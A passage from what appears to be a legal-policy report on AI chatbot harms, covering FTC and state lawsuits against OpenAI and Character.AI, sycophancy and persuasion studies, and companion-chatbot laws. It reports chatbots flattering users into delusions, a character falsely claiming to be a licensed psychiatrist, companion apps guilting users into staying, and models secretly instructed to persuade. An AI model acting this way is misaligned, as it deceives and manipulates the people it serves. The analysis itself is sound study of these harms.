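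Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a source familiar with the investigation, that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the FTC also plans to make executives testify. Such demands can precede a lawsuit, but they are not an accusation.

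The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case, in which it could argue that the companies described their systems to customers as safer than they were. An unfairness case would fit the break-ins more closely, because the victim is the website's owner, who may never have seen an advertisement for the agent. The commissioners who rejected the unfairness theory in the Rytr case might accept it here, because the companies were running the agents themselves, not just selling a tool that customers misused.

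### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida's June 2026 suit relies only partly on consumer law, but the eight states that sued on 14 October rely mainly on it. They are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the technology newsletter Platformer. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

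The states do complain about sycophancy, but their main legal claim is that OpenAI lied about its product. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe even though it gives dangerous medical advice. The Arizona Attorney General's Office also emphasized deception in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. If OpenAI had released the same chatbot without suggesting that it was safe, the states would have a much weaker case.

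The states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That request has very little to do with advertising. Courts normally tailor an order to the violation a plaintiff has proved, so a judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents about medical advice would probably hesitate to supervise its research. The request makes more sense as an attempt to bring a severe risk before a judge when no other law offers a way to do so.

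OpenAI has responded that it has built strong protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. It says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those figures describe typical users, but the complaints concern people who became absorbed in the chatbot or were already in trouble.

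Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it, and that the company has since added safeguards. The argument about prior crises would help OpenAI much more against a family's wrongful death claim than against a state's deception claim. Later safeguards would not make an earlier false statement true, but they might persuade a judge that a sweeping order was unnecessary.

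All nine suits were at an early stage in mid-October. Florida had asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction to block the development of ChatGPT and restrict OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology. A group of 42 states, led by New York, was also investigating the company over product safety and privacy.

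### The Meta cases as a model

The states are following an approach that has already worked against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million.

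New Mexico's statute allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the jury's figure implies at least 75,000 violations. At the $10,000 maximum that Florida is seeking, the same number of violations would cost OpenAI $750 million. State consumer laws commonly provide penalties for a first offence, which largely explains why states can demand sums that the FTC cannot.

Also in August, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion, which ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Forty-two attorneys general had begun the litigation in 2023. The states did not need a social media statute to win the settlement, which is strong evidence that old laws can reach harms spread across millions of people.

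The approach used against Meta may not transfer neatly to OpenAI. OpenAI publicly described the dangers of its flattering GPT-4o update in May 2025. The states can use that account to prove what the company knew, but OpenAI can use it to argue that it had told the public. However, Meta could say that its users wrote most of the harmful posts, and OpenAI would have a harder time making that argument because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

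A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. After Meta agreed to new safety measures, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI now says it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that adopts a safer design alone may lose users to rivals.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Consumer law outside the United States can also turn a problem with a model's output into a question of what its developer tells users. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It suspected DeepSeek of failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made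 binding commitments to give clearer warnings.

The case produced a remedy in months, and the authority did not need to find anyone injured by a false answer. A good warning has some value because users who expect errors can check important answers. But the chatbot may still give the same false answer, and the warning does not protect users who ignore it.

### Companies that promise less

A company could avoid many of these cases by making fewer promises, but not all of them, because deception law also covers implied claims and misleading omissions. A company that sells a chatbot as a homework helper for children implies that the chatbot is reasonably safe for them, even if it never uses the word "safe". An enforcer would have more trouble proving deception by a developer that released a model with no description beyond its name.

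A company has a better defence if it honestly discloses a harmful design. Under the FTC's proposal, truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception (extract reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies would have to make such disclosures clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly. If a companion app displayed the message "This character will agree with you and try to keep you talking" at the start of every chat, an adult who carried on would struggle to claim deception. An unfairness claim would also be weaker, because the company could argue that the user had chosen the risk. That argument would be less effective for children, since courts are less likely to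 think that a 13-year-old could reasonably have avoided the injury.

Consumer law is also poorly suited to cases where the victim is not a consumer. The two people killed at Florida State University may never have read anything OpenAI wrote about ChatGPT. A state can seek penalties for what the company told its users, but those penalties depend on the number of violations and would not necessarily rise with the number of deaths.

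Deception law also gives companies a reason to say little about safety. If a developer publishes detailed commitments, enforcers can compare them with its conduct, but they have much less to use against a rival that publishes nothing. Reporting bad test results is less risky than making reassuring claims, but a cautious lawyer might advise against both.

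## Sycophancy and emotional dependence: injury claims and companion-chatbot laws

An injury claim requires that someone was hurt, but it does not depend on what a company promised about its chatbot. Experiments show fairly clearly that flattery worsens people's judgement, and families have sued over deaths they blame partly on flattery. It is much less clear how often flattery leads to death or another injury a court would recognise.

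### What flattery does to ordinary users

The October 2025 version of the sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues contained two experiments. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among answers that took a clear position, 47% endorsed what the user had done or planned.

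In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either backed them or did not. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants drafted a message to the other person, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The effects were smaller in the third experiment, where people discussed their own conflicts. The differences of 25% and 10% given earlier amount to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale.

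The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much. A friendlier or more machine-like tone made no difference to their judgement either.

The main weakness is the comparison group. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The results therefore measure the difference between flattery and criticism, and part of that difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

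The study's title also mentions dependence, but the evidence for it is that flattered participants were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Satisfied customers of almost any product would also be more willing to use it again. One short session cannot show whether people come to rely on a chatbot at the expense of their friends.

### How a rational user can be drawn into a delusion

Some users are misled far more deeply than anyone in those experiments. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues retell his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and ask whether such a spiral can happen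 without any error in reasoning.

Their answer comes from a simulation in which vaccines are safe, but a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence, like the day's headlines, and reports one to her. Each headline has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. She assumes the chatbot picks headlines at random and, given that assumption, updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires.

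Every headline therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After *m* misleading headlines and *c* correct ones, her odds in favour of the false belief are

$$\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} = 1.5^{\,m-c}$$

She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has seen 12 more misleading headlines than correct ones. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because only 40% of what she sees is misleading.

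Suppose the chatbot always flatters her but never lies. When she voices the false belief, it looks for a true headline that supports that belief. The chance that at least one of the two headlines does so is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Most of what she hears is then accurate but misleading, and each such headline makes her more likely to voice the false belief again. A chatbot that can also invent headlines does more damage. If it flatters users in every round, half of the simulated users end up convinced of the falsehood.

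Chandra and colleagues then tried warning users that the chatbot might flatter them, and the users estimated from its answers how often it did. Fewer users spiralled, but when the chatbot flattered them in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still spiralled more often than with an impartial one. When it flattered them more often than that, they noticed and stopped listening. Among warned users, a chatbot that flattered them with only true statements did more harm than one that made things up, because selective truth is harder to detect. Economists have described a similar effect in which a prosecutor wins more convictions by choosing what evidence to produce, even when the judge knows the strategy.

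The warned user supports the paper's title better than the unwarned user, who is not quite "ideal" because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user in the model also has no other source of information. A sceptical friend or a newspaper would pull her back towards the truth, and it may matter that Torres had cut off his family. The researchers chose the numbers for convenience, so the model shows how a spiral can happen but not how often. It suggests that a law against false statements would miss some spirals.

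### How many users are in trouble

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to count.

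These figures cannot show that ChatGPT caused any harm. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide each year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such users even if it harmed none of them. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis.

The research on dependence has the same difficulty. Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not how long each person used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

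We can infer even less about rates from counts of the worst cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling documented by the Human Line Project, a support group. They also cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. The flattering GPT-4o update was live for a few days in April 2025, so OpenAI could learn more by comparing signs of crisis in its logs from those days with the weeks before and after.

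### From flattery to a wrongful death claim

Flattery alone gives a plaintiff almost no grounds to sue, but every court recognizes death as an injury. Once someone has died, lawyers can argue that flattery was one of the causes, and they normally do so in three ways.

Injured users may argue that the design was defective. Under one common test, a design is defective if a safer and practical alternative existed, so OpenAI's quick return to an older version of GPT-4o would be useful evidence for anyone the flattering update injured. Users may also argue that the company failed to warn them of a danger it knew about or should have known about, but they would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Or they may argue negligence.

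The research on warnings would both help and hurt plaintiffs. If warned users still spiral, a company can argue that its missing warning changed nothing, but the plaintiff can reply that the company had to fix the design because a warning would not have been enough.

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's suicide, filed in October 2024, was the first to test these claims. In the May 2025 ruling described earlier, Judge Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks clearly fall on the product side, but sycophancy is harder to place. It can resemble a product defect because training builds it into the model, but it consists entirely of what the model writes to the user.

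No higher court will rule on the point in Garcia's case, because hers was one of several suits over teenagers' suicides and self-harm that Character.AI settled in early 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, was part of the agreement.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They plead defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Among the defects they list is ChatGPT's tendency to validate whatever he expressed. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which would help show that the danger was foreseeable. In October 2025 they added an allegation that the company had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died. OpenAI denies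 responsibility, and the strict liability claims would fail if courts accepted its argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

Even if the Raines win, their case might do little to clarify whether a company can be held liable for a chatbot's flattery. Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so they cannot blame that update for his death. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, and a jury could find the company liable for that alone.

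British Columbia's suit against OpenAI has even less to do with flattery. It concerns the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in which the attacker and eight other people died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over violent content the previous June but decided not to tell the police. Such a case depends less on the chatbot's tone than on what the company knew and whether it owed a duty to people who had never used its product. If courts recognise a duty to report threats, companies will have to monitor private conversations more closely, which privacy regulators may object to.

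### What public authorities fear and what they charge

The December 2025 letter from a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general is the clearest official statement that sycophancy is itself a danger. They define it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval and write that it has harmed people with no earlier vulnerability as well as children and the mentally ill. Besides the tests and recalls described earlier, they asked companies to display a permanent on-screen warning, notify users exposed to harmful flattery, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. But the letter brings no charges, and the cases that states have brought against Character.AI look rather different.

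| Action | Harm feared | Breach charged |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | Delusions, psychosis, suicide | None; the letter lists laws that companies may be breaking |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | Suicide, manipulation and sexual content reaching children | Deceptive and unfair practices, misuse of children's data, unjust enrichment |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI, May 2026 | Patients relying on a fake psychiatrist | Practising medicine without a licence |
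| Italy against Replika, 2025 fine | Harm to children and emotionally fragile adults | No legal basis for using data, a poor privacy notice, no effective age check |

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) opens by alleging that Character.AI "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". It uses the language of product liability, calling the app defective and unreasonably dangerous, but none of its five counts is a product liability claim. In the first count, Kentucky accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices, chiefly for presenting the app as safe and suitable for children. Three more counts concern children's data and privacy, and in the last Kentucky seeks to make the company give up its profits. Kentucky also calls the exploitation of children's psychological weaknesses unconscionable, but under a heading about collecting their data.

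Kentucky seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. It also named the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. They had worked on a similar chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. The state quotes Shazeer as wanting to launch Character.AI as fast as possible, a statement that could help show that any violation was wilful.

Other states could easily copy the complaint. Lawyers at O'Melveny call it a template in *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) and note that the private firm representing Kentucky had a leading role in the opioid and social media cases. They advise companies to review their design and safety work as well as their marketing. So even a case built on data and advertising might lead a company to change how its chatbot behaves.

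Pennsylvania took a narrower approach. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, which the site described as a doctor of psychiatry. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

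The state alleges one violation, of its Medical Practice Act. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*, a law firm comment on the case, notes that the Act is decades old and that a user had created the character. The Act suits this problem unusually well because the state does not have to prove that anyone was injured, which avoids disputes about causation. However, the state seeks only an order to stop, and the violation is posing as a doctor. If Emilie had not claimed to be a doctor and had just agreed with everything a depressed user wrote, the state would have had a much harder case.

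In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, because of the risks to children and fragile users, including emotional harm. In 2025 it fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, giving them an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective way of checking ages. Luka could correct all three breaches and still sell lonely adults a companion that never disagrees with them, although an effective age check would keep out some children.

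### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Its legal troubles cannot have helped, but that explanation does not show that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

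The states' part in the Character.AI bankruptcy shows how existing law can change what a case is about. Several states had started investigating after Garcia's suit over a child's death. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that the chatbots exposed young users to sexual and violent conduct and encouraged them to take illegal drugs. The issue before the bankruptcy court, however, was who would own the chats.

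Those chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). They relied on the company's promise not to sell personal information and on federal law protecting the data of children under 13. They also told the court that the chatbot service itself appeared to violate state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, but their other objections concerned data and an anonymous bidder. The judge made the company name Octave Advisors, the investment firm behind that bidder.

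Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models on data it had no right to use. He quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform from Octave's vehicle, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. It also said the new owner would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. The court has yet to approve the sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

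The states had asked for children's chats to be left out, so this is at least a partial success. But Kentucky alleges that children easily got past the age limits by entering a false birth date, and the company may count those children as adults. The sale also includes the models, which retain whatever they learned from an account's chats even after the account is removed.

The bankruptcy also illustrates Shavell's point that liability deters a company poorly when the harm could exceed what it can pay. The two winning bids total little more than the company's known debts, so anyone who wins damages later will compete with other creditors for very little money. Bankruptcy pauses private lawsuits against the company. States can generally keep enforcing public safety laws, but they cannot freely collect what they win. Only the company has filed for bankruptcy, so Kentucky's claims against its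 founders may matter more.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that people use for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. New York's law on such chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025.

| | California | New York | China (draft) |
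|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Tell users it is not human at the start and at least every three hours | Tell users it is AI; prompt a break after two hours |
| Crisis | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help | A person must take over when a user threatens suicide |
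| Children | Reminders every three hours to take a break; limits on sexual content | No separate duties | A special mode; a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Who enforces | People injured by a violation | The state attorney general | Regulators |
| Sanction | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees | Up to $15,000 a day | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

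California's law makes it much easier for individuals to sue. It provides at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees, so a family could afford to bring a case that would otherwise be worth very little. A company that left out the required reminders for 10,000 teenagers could owe at least $10 million. But each teenager would have to show that the violation had injured them, and it is hard to say what injury a missing reminder causes. New York avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to the attorney general, who does not need an injured client. However, the law goes unenforced if the attorney general is busy or uninterested.

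So far, the main American cases against chatbot companies rest on older law, partly because the deaths in the Garcia and Raine cases came before either statute took effect. There is little public information about how well companies follow the new rules. California will require them to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but the first reports are not due until July 2027.

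The crisis protocols address the gravest harm directly, and they apply whether or not the chatbot caused the crisis. The evidence for the disclosure duties is weaker, since flattery swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants just as much when they knew an AI had written it. A reminder might still help a child who believes the character is real, or prompt someone to log off after three hours, but it is unlikely to make an adult discount praise. A warning meant to do that would have to be about flattery, as the attorneys general proposed, and judging by Chandra and colleagues' model, even that would only partly work.

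China's draft goes further in regulating how chatbots relate to users. It bans emotional manipulation and bars companies from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing users' social lives or fostering addiction. These rules protect adults as well as children. An American legislature that copied them would run into the free speech and vagueness problems described earlier. Chinese regulators have more freedom to decide case by case, but companies there are less certain about what is banned, and users have less protection against a regulator who dislikes what a chatbot is telling them.

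### Flattery without an injury

Suppose a man skips his brother's wedding because of an old debt and asks a chatbot whether he was right. It replies that he protected his boundaries. He never apologises, and the brothers stop speaking. He is an adult, he is not in crisis, and the chatbot has not posed as a doctor or misused his data. Its reply may not even be false, since there is no fact a court could check it against. He would probably rate the reply positively, and he has no injury that a court would compensate.

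A state could still try to bring a deception case if the company had advertised honest advice. Otherwise, none of the claims described above fits, and the California and New York statutes do not forbid a chatbot from taking the user's side. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm", which is accurate for a case like this one.

There are reasons to leave such cases alone. Friends and horoscopes also flatter people, few people would want a judge to decide whether a man owed his brother an apology, and many users get real comfort from a chatbot that takes their side. The comparison with friends is weak, though, because one model can give the same kind of answer to hundreds of millions of people, far more than any friend could reach. Much of the harm also falls on people who never chose to use the chatbot, such as the brother, who has lost a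 relationship and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

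## Manipulation and persuasion at scale: why few cases exist

If a chatbot talks a voter out of an opinion, she is in much the same legal position as the man who never apologised to his brother. She has lost no money, she may have enjoyed the conversation, and everything the chatbot told her may have been true. But researchers have measured political persuasion on a much larger scale than flattery, so there is better evidence of how much it changes people.

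### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive chat. The researchers estimate that a model using every technique that worked would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

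The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, ahead of storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. About 30% of the factual claims from the most persuasive set-ups were wrong, compared with 16% on average. But the errors do not seem to explain the persuasiveness, because instructing one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive. A law against false statements would therefore probably leave most of the persuasive effect intact.

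Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots around real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, four times the effect of traditional video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The models also tried to dissuade the other candidate's supporters from voting.

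The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

Most of the persuasive effect fades within a month. About a third of the American effect remained, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained for GPT-4o. A campaign could still benefit by starting shortly before polling day.

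Changing someone's opinion also doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on both political attitudes and behaviour. But the people in these studies had volunteered for an experiment, and Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

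### Eight weeks of quiet hints

Outside experiments, people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Anthropic found that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 conversations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, let registered voters get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot.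 At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The one open argument moved opinion about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hints did (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations). If the policy had been on a ballot, the open argument would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hints by about 1, though the estimate for the hints is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Velez and colleagues compare the hints' effect to the effect campaign adverts have on how much people like a candidate.

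Part of the explanation is that 40% of the people in the secret group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to prompt it. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

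$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open argument, so rarity cannot explain the whole difference. A passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained discussion. The hints had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

A determined company might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues did, since they changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and told it to be discreet. But they also paid people to have ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. They expect the effect to be smaller in a high-profile election.

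### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

The arguments in these experiments mostly gave people reasons, so many of them would not count as manipulation. Some companion apps come closer. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or acting as though the user could not leave. One app, Flourish, never used these tactics, which suggests that they are a design choice.

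The researchers then tried the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This is fairly direct evidence of influence that bypasses a person's reasons, but the study measured a slightly longer chat, not whether anyone became dependent on an app or neglected their friends.

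American law applies to manipulative design when it costs people money. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked people into subscribing to Prime and made it hard to cancel. A companion app that makes it hard to say goodbye uses a similar method, but if the app is free, the user loses only time and attention. The contract law doctrine of undue influence lets a court cancel an agreement that someone obtained by overpowering another person's will, but it also requires a transaction.

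### Why persuaded voters have no claim

American courts protect political argument more strongly than almost any other speech, and the protection extends to many falsehoods. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie about a ballot measure. In 2025 Judge Mendez, who had relied on Section 230 to reject California's takedown rule for election deepfakes, struck down another of the state's deepfake laws under the First Amendment. The main exception is narrow. The Supreme Court indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages meant to mislead people about how, when or whether they can vote.

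Even without the First Amendment, a persuaded voter would struggle to prove that a chatbot had caused her vote. Suppose that half of voters would have supported a measure anyway and that an open argument raises this to 71%, the size of shift that Velez and colleagues found. The earlier formula for the probability of causation then gives

$$P = \frac{R-1}{R} = \frac{1.42-1}{1.42} \approx 0.30$$

for any one supporter. For secret hints that raise support from 50% to 51%, it is about 2%. Both are below the even odds that a civil plaintiff must beat, and a secret ballot makes it hard to prove how anyone voted in the first place. Even with proof, she would lack a recognised loss, because a vote she cast freely still counts.

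Campaign finance law could apply indirectly. Federal law bars companies from contributing to candidates, so a developer that steered its chatbot to favor a candidate at the candidate's request might have made an illegal contribution. If the developer acted alone, it could rely on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which protects companies' independent spending on political advocacy.

### The fake Biden calls

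The best-known American case about AI and voting began in January 2024, when Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid a New Orleans magician $150 for a recording in an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company played it to voters in 9,581 calls. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both. The caller ID showed the household number of a prominent local Democrat who had nothing to do with the calls.

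| Proceeding | Law | What the case depended on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal fine for Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | A false caller ID and an intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million |
| Federal case against Lingo Telecom, which carried calls | Caller ID authentication rules | The company's checks on callers | $1 million settlement |
| State prosecution of Kramer | New Hampshire election law | Deterring voters by deception; impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
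| Civil suit against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, telephone law and two state election laws | Intimidation; a prerecorded voice without consent; missing or false information about the caller | Default judgment for the plaintiffs |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, imposed the fine in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) notes that a violation of the caller ID law does not depend on what the caller says. The agency used the cloned voice and the misleading message as evidence of Kramer's intent, and it did not have to show that anyone had believed them. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Severity therefore raised the penalty, but the legal basis for the case was the false phone number.

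The government may never collect the fine. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines because they are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* explains that people have to pay only after the Justice Department wins a jury trial.

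State prosecutors came closer to charging Kramer with influencing voters. New Hampshire bans knowingly using deceptive or misleading means to try to deter someone from voting, with a maximum of seven years in prison for each count. By his trial in June 2025, Kramer faced 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted arranging the calls, which he described as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. The jury acquitted him without giving reasons,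 but these arguments concerned the wording of existing offences, not whether the calls had changed anyone's mind.

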